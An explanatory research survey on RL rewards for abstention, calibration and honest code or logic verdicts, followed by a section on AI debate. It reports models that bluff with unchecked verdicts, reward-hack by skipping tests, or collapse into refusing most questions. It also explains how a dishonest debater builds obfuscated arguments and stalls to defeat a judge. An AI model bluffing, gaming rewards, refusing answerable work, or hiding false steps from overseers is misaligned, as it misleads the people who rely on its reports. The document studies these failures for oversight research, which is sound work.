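Using this reward directly in GRPO makes the model learn less from correct answers. In a group of eight responses with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6 and the new abstention reward is 0.67. The higher reward raises the group's mean and standard deviation, which lowers the correct answer's advantage (how strongly training reinforces it) from +2.12 to +1.54. TIAR therefore runs ordinary GRPO with rewards of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. In the example, this raises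 each abstention's advantage from +0.71 to +1.37 and leaves the others unchanged.

The adjustment doesn't move the 50% threshold. Ordinary GRPO with TruthRL's reward already encourages abstaining when p̂ is below 0.5 and discourages it when p̂ is above 0.5. TIAR's added term always has the same sign, so it only strengthens this effect, and it has no effect in a group where every response is an abstention. The measured benefit is small. With Llama 3.1, TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than TruthRL on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, and its average accuracy was 72.6% against TruthRL's 72.7%. Each result comes from a single training run. Applying the adjustment at 30% strength made both measures worse than leaving it out, which suggests that chance variation between runs is large compared with the gain.

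Search agents, which look up several documents before they answer, have an extra reason to abstain too soon, because a refusal takes one line while a successful search takes many steps. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this behavior "lazy refusal" in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for refusing. With a refusal reward of only 0.05, an agent that had not first learned from example searches refused 99.9% of questions. It should have refused only those it had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Without the refusal reward, the same agent reached 49% accuracy.

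GRPO's normalisation may explain why such a small reward did so much damage. In a group of six failed searches and two refusals, dividing by the standard deviation gives each refusal an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. These values would be the same if refusing earned a full point. The size of the reward matters only when some searches in the group succeed, which may rarely happen early in training.

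AWA-RL sets a refusal reward for each question. Before this stage of training, a version of the agent that always answers attempts every question, which gives an estimated success rate p for each one. Refusing then earns 1 − p^γ, where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.3, refusing earns 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2, so the lower γ makes the question worth trying. A lower γ also allows for improvement during training, when the reward still depends on the earlier estimate. If the agent's success rate on a question rises from 10% to 60%, refusing still earns 0.90 at γ = 1, more than an attempt is worth, but only 0.37 at γ = 0.2.

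A second component measures the refusal rate across each training batch. When the actual rate m is above the rate μ implied by the estimates, the program lowers a refusal reward r by (r + 1)(m − μ)/(1 − μ). For example, if μ is 20% and m is 60%, a reward of 0.21 falls to about −0.39. The program raises the reward when refusals are too rare. The correction has to act early, because lowering the reward has no effect in a group where every response is already a refusal.

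At γ = 0.2, the agent trained without example searches refused 25% of questions and answered 46% correctly, and 59% of the answers it gave were right. An agent that had first learned from examples answered 52.9% of questions correctly with AWA-RL, and 66.2% of its answers were right. With a fixed reward of 0.2, those figures were 48.8% and 64.9%. The per-question reward is therefore somewhat better when the agent starts with good search skills and much better when it doesn't.

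### Rewarding stated confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q, as derived earlier from the Brier score.

Suppose four of eight responses are correct and four are wrong. In each group of four, two responses state 90% confidence and two state 50%. The table shows the push before any division by the standard deviation.

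| Response | Reward | Push relative to the average of 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 90% confident | 0.99 | +0.82 |
| Correct, 50% confident | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, 50% confident | −0.25 | −0.42 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | −0.81 | −0.98 |

Training favors correct answers over wrong ones. Its pushes add up to a gain for the two pairs of responses that state 50% confidence and a loss for those that state 90%, as they should when the model is right half the time. Training doesn't depend on the model happening to say "I don't know", and even eight wrong answers give a useful signal if their stated confidences differ.

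The penalty on the stated confidence q must be bounded for this to work. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better by giving it.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for ordinary RLVR. A separate classifier that judged the RLVR model's answers had a calibration error of 0.07, nearly as low as RLCR's, but required training and running a second large model.

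After stated thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues averaged over all values of t, which gave the same reward, and used it to train Qwen3-4B. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, calibration error fell from 0.22 with ordinary training to 0.03, and accuracy rose from 70.5% to 75.5%. They also tested the critic, a network that some training algorithms already use to predict the reward. Its predictions served as a good confidence score in mathematics and required no extra training.

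Mohamadi and colleagues compared their Reinforced Hesitation models with an RLCR model on MATH, releasing the RLCR model's answers only when q reached the threshold for each λ. Their scores were within two points per hundred problems at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but Reinforced Hesitation scored about 4 points higher at λ = 2 and λ = 5 and 18.6 points higher at λ = 10. At λ = 10, the RLCR model solved 43% of problems and declined 55%, while the specialised Reinforced Hesitation model solved 63% and declined 34%, with nearly equal error rates. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 hardly changed the RLCR model's results, which suggests that it seldom stated a confidence between those values. A developer who knows the penalty in advance may get better results by training for it directly, although the researchers who made this comparison also proposed that method.

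### Transfer to new subjects

A model could learn to abstain on questions that resemble its training failures without learning anything general about its limits. The main evidence against this comes from tests on subjects not covered in training, and the results are mixed.

At a high penalty, the medical models transferred well from MedMCQA's short questions (median 11 words) to MedQA's clinical cases (median 114 words). The λ = 5 model answered 7.3% of MedMCQA questions with 87.0% accuracy and 5.6% of MedQA questions with 85.7% accuracy. At λ = 1, coverage rose from 54% on MedMCQA to 76% on MedQA, and accuracy among answers fell from 59% to 57%, so the boundary between answering and abstaining shifted with the question format.

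TruthRL's training on factual questions slightly improved Llama's results on GSM8K school mathematics. Correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, wrong ones fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and the model abstained on only 2.7%. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which uses supervised examples to teach the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had answered incorrectly. That model's abstentions carried over to mathematics, where it declined 91% of the GSM8K problems, most of which it could previously solve.

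RLCR's calibration partly generalized to six unfamiliar datasets. Its calibration error across them was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 for the RLVR model, but that was still seven times its error on the training task.

Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill and tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The model's ranking of its answers improved, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. But only 5.8% of its answers were right. If it had released only answers with a stated confidence of at least 50%, 54% of its decisions to answer or withhold would have been correct, compared with 94% if it had withheld every answer. The critic's predictions, which were the best calibrated in mathematics, had a calibration error of 0.67 on SimpleQA.

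### Small models and known answers

The models in these experiments have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models also use reinforcement learning but, as Mohamadi and colleagues note, do not document their reward functions, so outsiders cannot tell whether similar rewards already contribute to the higher abstention rates of some recent models. Larger models might be less prone to collapse because they succeed more often early in training. The results of Jha and colleagues suggest this, but they cover only two models, too few to establish a trend.

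The need for known answers is the more serious limitation for oversight. Every reward in this section requires a program or a second model to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which is like having a reviewer who catches every error or nearly every one. Even TIAR, with one of the smallest training sets, used 656 questions with reference answers. At 40 hours per question, as in the earlier code-review example, one person would need about 13 years of full-time work to produce that answer key. A developer could instead train on questions that are quick to check and rely on the model to apply what it learned to questions that take much longer, but none of these experiments tested that.

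## When the checker can confirm only one of the possible answers

For many questions about code, a grader can confirm one answer but not the other. The reviewer can run an input that is supposed to crash the 4,000-line change and see whether it does. But no practical number of tests without a crash would confirm that the change is safe.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated this with a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A computer that tests a billion per second would finish in about seven months, but for 64-bit integers it would need about 10^22 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and that a convincing case for correctness has to draw on the program's internal structure.

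A formal proof lets the checker confirm the answer "safe" as well as "unsafe". According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. But a proof covers only properties that someone has stated precisely, and these rarely include whether a change does what its author intended.

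Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, encountered this asymmetry when they trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming-contest problems. In a trial run, they based the reward only on whether the verdict was correct. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could get a high reward by calling programs faulty without testing them. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

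Their final reward gives 0.05 of a point for a correct "faulty" verdict and most of the rest for an input that breaks the program. A correct "accepted" verdict earns the full point without evidence. With this reward, the share of faulty programs for which the model found a breaking input rose from 41% to 63%. The scheme depends on the contests' official tests, which supply a trusted verdict for every training program. Those tests are imperfect, since the model found valid counterexamples to some programs that had passed them. On an over-budget question the overseer has no such verdict, so she must either reward "correct" verdicts without evidence or leave true ones unrewarded.

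### A guaranteed payment against a risky one

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov work out when rewarding an unsupported answer trains a model to bluff. In their code task, the model sees a short Python function and its specification, and answers "correct" or "buggy". "Correct" earns a reward of b whether or not it is true. "Buggy" earns r if the model also gives an input on which the function fails, and nothing otherwise.

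One buggy function, meant to return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. For a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so those three inputs are a counterexample that a checker can confirm. Before reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter coding model's most likely answer was that the function was correct, although three of eight sampled answers contained a valid counterexample.

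Bottman and Oblomkov could have exposed every bluff by running hidden tests. They left the tests out of the reward so that each buggy program would stand in for one that tests miss. They used the same payment structure in two other settings:

| | Python | Datalog | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns b without a check | "Correct" | "Derivable", without a valid proof | "I don't know" |
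| Earns r if the check accepts it | "Buggy", with a counterexample | "Underivable", with a list of everything that can be derived | A numerical answer |
| Cases where the unchecked answer is right | Correct programs | Derivable goals | None |

Datalog is a simple logic language. Each problem gives some facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and asks whether a goal follows from them. Both answers can have certificates, and a valid proof of "derivable" earns 1. An unproved "derivable" earns b, a deliberate flaw that makes the answer behave like "correct" in the code task while an exact checker remains available for measurement.

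Let p be the share of the model's attempts whose certificates the checker accepts. Suppose GRPO samples n answers to one buggy program, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts. A bluff earns b for certain and an attempt earns pr on average, so the group's expected average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from each kind of answer gives

bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

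In every group that contains both attempts and bluffs, training therefore favours whichever earns more on average. The baseline prediction is therefore that honesty survives when pr/b > 1. For the coding model, p = 0.735. With b = 0.3 and r = 0.327, an attempt earns 0.24 on average, so the ratio is 0.80 and bluffs win. Raising r to 0.51 raises the average to 0.375 and the ratio to 1.25.

### The pull of the correct programs

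The baseline leaves out the correct programs, for which "correct" is the true answer and training rightly reinforces it. Because the same network weights produce the verdict on every program, learning to say "correct" on those programs also makes the model more likely to say it on buggy ones.

Let h be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. On average, a group of n answers pushes that program's verdict towards "buggy" by

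(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for "buggy" − average reward for "correct").

The factor h(1 − h) is 1/4 when the two verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the verdict never varies, because a group with only one verdict leaves nothing to compare. The difference in rewards is pr − b for a buggy program and −c for a correct one, where c is the amount the model loses by wrongly answering "buggy". In the code task, c equals b.

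Adding up the pushes from all programs gives the expected effect of a training step on the verdict for a buggy program, up to a positive constant:

W_t(p̃r − b) − sW_o c.

- W_t and W_o are the sums of h(1 − h) over the buggy and the correct programs. They measure how unsettled the model's verdicts still are in each class.
- p̃ is the success rate with each program weighted by h(1 − h), so it mostly reflects programs on which the model still gives both verdicts.
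- s, the coupling, is how strongly an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to the effect of updating on another buggy program. It is 0 if the model learns the two separately and 1 if every update moves both alike.

The expression is positive, and the model becomes more honest, when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c/(W_t b).

κ is the extra margin that honest attempts need to overcome the pull of the correct programs. For the coding model before training, Bottman and Oblomkov measured s = 0.89, W_o/W_t = 1.04 and p̃ = 0.67, which makes κ about 0.92. At r = 0.51, if W_t is 10, the buggy programs push towards "buggy" with a strength of 0.42 and the correct programs push the other way with a strength of 2.8, so the model should bluff more at first, even though pr/b is 1.25. Honesty should rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1.

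The formula is an approximation for small steps, and it replaces the programs' separate effects on one another with an average. It also gives only the direction of the next step. Where a run ends depends on how p̃ and κ change during training.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before reinforcement learning and trained models at ratios on both sides of 1. Depending on the task, they define honesty as the share of buggy programs the model calls buggy, the share of underivable goals it calls underivable, or the share of mathematics problems it answers. A run "survives" if honesty ends at 60% or more and "collapses" if it ends at 20% or less. The depth of a Datalog task is the number of levels in its proofs. "Sharpened" models had extra training that rewarded only valid certificates.

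| Condition | p | Nearest pr/b where every run collapsed | Nearest pr/b where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
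| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants. The evidence is weaker for code, because at a ratio of 1.25 the coding model's honesty fell to 0% and had recovered only to 39% when training stopped, which counts as undecided. Most of the figures in the last two columns also come from only one run each.

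In a cleaner comparison, the original and sharpened versions of the depth-3 Datalog model started out about equally honest, at 94% and 97%. With r/b fixed at 1.39, none of the three runs from the original model stayed honest, while all three from the sharpened model did. The same reward can therefore produce a bluffing model or an honest one, depending on how good the model already is at producing certificates.

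These experiments use small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for only 30 to 200 steps under artificial rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov also use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would move the threshold for the depth-2 model to about pr/b = 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

### Why a real check beats a random payment

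Some runs survived just below the threshold. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability p, whether or not its certificate was valid. The two rewards are equal on average at the start of training, but only the checker's reward rises as the model's certificates improve.

On the depth-2 task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, honesty collapsed to 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, honesty survived in five runs with the checker and the outcome was undecided in two, while honesty collapsed in every lottery run.

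The rise in the success rate explains the recoveries. At a ratio of 0.95, attempts earn more than bluffs once 81% of them are valid, and the checked models went from 77% to 86–87%. To test whether the models were just attempting easier problems, Bottman and Oblomkov compared their attempts with the original model's success on the same problems. By the end of training, about 11 points of a 12-point gain came from better certificates and about one from easier problems.

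The "race" in the title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing, because a model that stops attempting certificates gets no practice at them. A simulation fitted to other depth-3 runs put the chance of survival at 4–13% for each of the three checked runs at a ratio of 0.92. Bottman and Oblomkov recorded that prediction before those runs finished. None survived, but they ended at 20–47% honesty, compared with 0.2% or less for the lottery.

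### An early dip and a ceiling

Above the threshold, the effect of the correct programs temporarily lowers honesty. In the depth-2 Datalog runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The model's responses to derivable goals soon became consistent, so W_o and κ shrank and the remaining comparison favoured attempts. Honesty began to recover some steps later than the formula implies, partly because the optimiser's momentum carries earlier updates forward.

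The dip was much deeper for code. To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coding model at the same 1.25 ratio but only on buggy programs, which makes κ zero. The dip disappeared, and after ten steps the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But by step 30 it also called every correct program buggy.

The same coupling means that an honest verdict can pay too well. If s′ measures the effect of buggy programs on the verdict for correct ones, the model starts to call correct programs buggy when

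p̃r/b > 1 + W_o c/(s′W_t b).

For both code models, this ceiling is at a pr/b of about 2.2. The table gives the percentage of test programs that each model judged correctly at the end of training.

| pr/b | Coder, buggy programs | Coder, correct programs | Phi, buggy programs | Phi, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
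| 2.00 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3.00 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Judged on the buggy programs alone, this ratio would have looked best. On the full test set, which has equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, the coder's accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at a ratio of 3. Even the best of these rewards improved accuracy by little more than the sampling error. Each result comes from one run, and no ratio between 2 and 3 was tested, so the results confirm the location of the ceiling only roughly.

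Training for debugging can produce a similar fault. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair buggy programs and rewarded them only when the result passed its unit tests. They then asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. After training, the share of these programs left unchanged fell from 31% to 19% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 31% to 27% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Adding a reward for changing only the faulty lines raised the shares to 48% and 46%, although the training set still contained no correct programs. Larger models can therefore have this fault too, but a more precise reward can reduce it.

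### Pay generously, then cut

Because practice raises the model's success rate, Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a high reward for certificates and lowering it later. The lower reward should be safe once p_t r/b is above 1, where p_t is the current success rate.

They trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the reward to a level that gave the original model a ratio of 0.95. Because p_t had reached 0.87 by then, the trained model's ratio was 1.06, and its honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. At depth 3, they used the sharpened model as the generously trained one. With the reward set to a level that gave the original model a ratio of 0.92, the sharpened model's three runs never fell below 67% honesty and ended at 78–82%. Runs that used that reward from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

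The sharpened model trained for 200 extra steps, so the comparison tests longer training as well as a different order of rewards. The order also matters less at depth 2, where models trained at 0.95 from the start recovered anyway. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on code, where a generous phase at a ratio of 3 would exceed the ceiling.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that calls every goal derivable might have lost the ability to tell which goals are derivable. To check, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the depth-2 model's activations before reinforcement learning. The probe predicted whether a goal was derivable with 99% accuracy, before the model had written any of its answer. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

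The probe still ranked derivable goals above underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable goals had shifted upwards, so with the original cutoff it labelled 55–98% of them derivable. The paper calls the behaviour bluffing because the model's activations still distinguished the two kinds of goal, while its answers did not. An overseer using such a probe would need some fresh problems with known answers to find the new cutoff.

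### When "I don't know" is the sure payment

In the mathematics setting, abstaining receives the guaranteed reward. A correct answer gets 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. Adding λ to all three changes nothing in GRPO, since the group average rises by the same amount. Abstaining then gets b = λ for certain, a correct answer gets r = 1 + λ, and an error gets 0. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when pr/b = 1, which gives the usual switching point, λ = p/(1 − p).

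The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 70.1% of its answers to grade-school problems right, so the critical penalty is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model at 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 and 4 times that penalty. Before training, it abstained on 2% of test problems.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy above which answering pays | pr/b | Test problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
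| 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1.07 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 0.78 | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. At 9.38, it needed 90% accuracy but had reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other when it stopped answering. Both resulting models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight samples. Most of those problems were probably worth answering at that penalty, so the training had not taught the models to decide question by question.

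Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, traced this kind of collapse to the hard questions in the training mix. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on easy and hard factual questions. On 500 questions that the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. What the model learned from the hard questions had spread to the easy ones, much as "correct" spreads from correct programs to buggy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

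A different training objective can also keep a model from always abstaining. In a maze experiment in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a distant goal and a fixed reward for retreating to a safe square. Under a close relative of GRPO, the agent retreated every time at every tested retreat reward of 0.3 or more. The paper's own method gives extra weight to successes when they are rare. When a language model trained with this method received a reward of 0.8 for abstaining on AIME competition problems, it gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% when abstaining earned no reward, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. The model solved far fewer than 80% of the problems, so its success rate was well below the threshold at which ordinary GRPO would favor answering over abstaining.

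### Paying for an over-budget report

These results suggest a problem with rewarding over-budget reports, although none of the experiments included one. If the overseer rewards every such report without checking whether the question really is over-budget, reporting becomes the sure way to earn reward, as bluffing is in the code task. Suppose an answer with a valid certificate earns 1 and the system can produce one 60% of the time. If a report earns 0.7, ordinary GRPO would favour reporting on every question, including those the system could have settled for the reviewer within her hour. If a report earns 0.5, attempts earn more on average.

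The reward for the report must also be higher than the reward for an unsupported "the change is safe", or the system will bluff instead. It must therefore fall between the reward for the unsupported answer and the average reward for an attempt. When the system rarely succeeds at producing certificates, those two rewards are very close together.

Questions that really are over-budget would correspond to the correct programs. The report is the right answer to those questions, but a system that learns to give it there could start giving it on questions it can settle. A developer who includes many over-budget questions may have to reward reports less at first and raise the reward as the system gets better at producing certificates, which is "generous, then cut" in other terms. Too small a reward could instead teach the system to attempt certificates on questions where no attempt can succeed.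 Checking a sample of the reports would make the reward less certain and ease the problem, but the overseer would then need a way to confirm that a question is over-budget.

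## Why a debate can end without a verdict

Debate, in which a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, could do some of the checking that an overseer lacks the resources to do. However, if the honest debater knows there is a flaw but can't locate it, the debate can end with no grounds for accepting either side's answer.

### Halving the dispute until one step is left

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how a short debate can settle a huge computation. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to split her claim into 95 primes in the lower half and 74 in the upper half. The other debater, Bob, says the figure for the upper half is wrong. Alice then claims 37 primes from 501 to 750 and 37 from 751 to 1,000, and Bob objects to the second figure. After about eight more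 splits, only one number is left, say 901, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge confirms that 901 is 17 × 53, and Bob wins.

In each round, the judge only has to check that the parts add up to the whole. Doubling the range adds one round, so counting the primes among numbers of up to 200 binary digits would take about 200 rounds. If Alice gives the true total, she can answer every objection with correct figures, and Bob loses.

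The general theorem covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Perfect play in Go with a turn limit is one example. The work required of the judge grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Bob needs that power to tell which half contains the error. For numbers with 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2^100 steps, more than any real system could carry out. They present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

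### Hiding one false step among a thousand

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics problems. They found remedies for evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but not for what they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither can find the error.

A dishonest debater can build one as follows:

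1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend those two statements in the same way, and keep going.

In an exact version from logic, the debater defends a false statement F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one assertion is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false, so nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion with two more in the same way, using new statements with the same odds. After ten levels there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false.

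Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test which shows that it does, without finding the factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

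The honest debater's best reply is that at least one of these claims must be wrong, but it can't say which. If it could always choose the right half, about a thousand choices would identify a factor, solving a problem that cryptographers rely on being too hard to solve. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that some step is wrong without saying where.

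Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They were more worried by the physics problems, which included an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They thought a debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every problem in this group. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so this judgement rests mostly on the participants' experience.

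### What the judge sees

When a challenger attacks a sound argument without naming a faulty step, the judge sees a long argument, which the claimant says is reliable and the challenger says probably contains a mistake. An obfuscated argument looks almost the same to her, because almost every step she checks in it is correct.

Suppose the judge thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. She checks 50 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. An argument with one false step would pass this check 95% of the time, so her estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed falls only from 50% to 49%. To lower it to 5%, she would have to check about 970 steps.

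Random checks work better for robust arguments, which fail only if many steps are wrong. If at least a tenth of the steps had to be false for the conclusion to fail, 50 checks would expose a failed argument more than 99% of the time. But honest arguments can also be fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees of honest physics arguments, each with about 30 steps and less than half complete. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, and they thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

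### What debaters with limited computation can establish

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with that power. In complexity terms, debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only what lies in the class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur one written proof. Arthur has limited time to check it and may use random choices. A family of yes-or-no questions belongs to MA if some proof has more than a two-thirds chance of convincing Arthur when the true answer is yes, and every proof has less than a one-third chance when it is no. Somebody must therefore be able to write down a complete argument for a yes answer that a checker with limited time can test reliably.

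Much of what experts know can't be laid out in steps that a layperson could verify. An expert may be right to feel 90% confident because of long experience with similar problems, yet be unable to write out such an argument for that confidence. Barnes and Christiano expect the same difficulty with AI systems that have learned useful shortcuts from data. A system might even be able to find any flaw that existed in its argument, but be unable to convince the judge that it could.

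### Who bears the burden of proof

At a stalemate, the judge can pick the side she thinks is more likely to be right, reject the claimant, split the reward or record no verdict. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. If the game is zero-sum and the claimant earns v at a stalemate, the challenger earns −v. The choice of v therefore divides the burden of proof between them. The challenger has to find a flaw to win if v is 1, and the claimant has to remove every doubt to win if v is −1.

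Suppose an honest claimant wins 60 of 100 debates, and the other 40 end in stalemates because its sound arguments are too long to check. A bluffing claimant that argues plainly wins 30 and loses 70. If it stalls with obfuscated arguments, it turns 60 of those losses into stalemates. The table shows each claimant's average reward.

| Rule at a stalemate | Honest claimant | Bluffer arguing plainly | Bluffer who stalls |
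|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likelier side, when the judge leans towards the claimant | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Reject the claimant | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Split the reward | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Record no verdict and leave the debate out of training | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

Stalling is useless to the bluffer only if a stalemate counts as a rejection of the claimant. This rule also greatly lowers the honest claimant's reward, and a dishonest challenger can lower it further. If the challenger turns 50 of the honest claimant's 60 wins into stalemates by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, the claimant's average reward falls to −0.8.

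Settling stalemates in favor of the side more likely to be right is unstable. If honest claimants and stalling bluffers are equally common, 60 of every 100 stalemates involve a bluff, so the judge should lean against the claimant. Bluffers then have less reason to stall. Once they become rare, the judge should go back to trusting claimants, which makes stalling worthwhile again.

Splitting the reward when a debate ends without a verdict gives both sides a reason to stall when they expect to lose. Leaving unresolved debates out of training removes the losses that would have taught the bluffer to stop bluffing. In the example, the bluffer has only 30 wins and 10 losses left to learn from.

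No choice of v removes the incentive to force a stalemate for both sides. A claimant about to lose gains 1 + v by forcing one, and a challenger about to lose gains 1 − v. These gains always add up to 2, so changing v to reduce one side's incentive increases the other's by the same amount.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies stalling in a mathematical model. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1 and may then reveal N facts to the judge. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. If the question depends on no more than N facts, the true answer is the best one to give, because an honest debater can reveal every relevant fact without the other debater's help.

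Suppose instead that each debater can reveal five facts, and the question is whether an odd number of six fair coins came up heads. If one debater shows five of the coins and the other reveals only irrelevant facts, the sixth coin stays hidden and the judge's belief stays at 50%. A debater that gives the true answer, 0 or 1, then loses to one that answers 0.5. The answer 0.5 is close to an over-budget report because it correctly describes what the judge will know at the end, even though both debaters know how the coins fell.

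Irving and colleagues had already proposed rewarding debaters who admit ignorance, if they can defend the admission. In their example, the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a longer game. Alice can claim that the game will go on too long to resolve, and Bob can test that claim by trying to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her.

Researchers have warned that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. The judge would notice if debaters constantly admitted ignorance, but she might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance and its opponent could not show that it should have.

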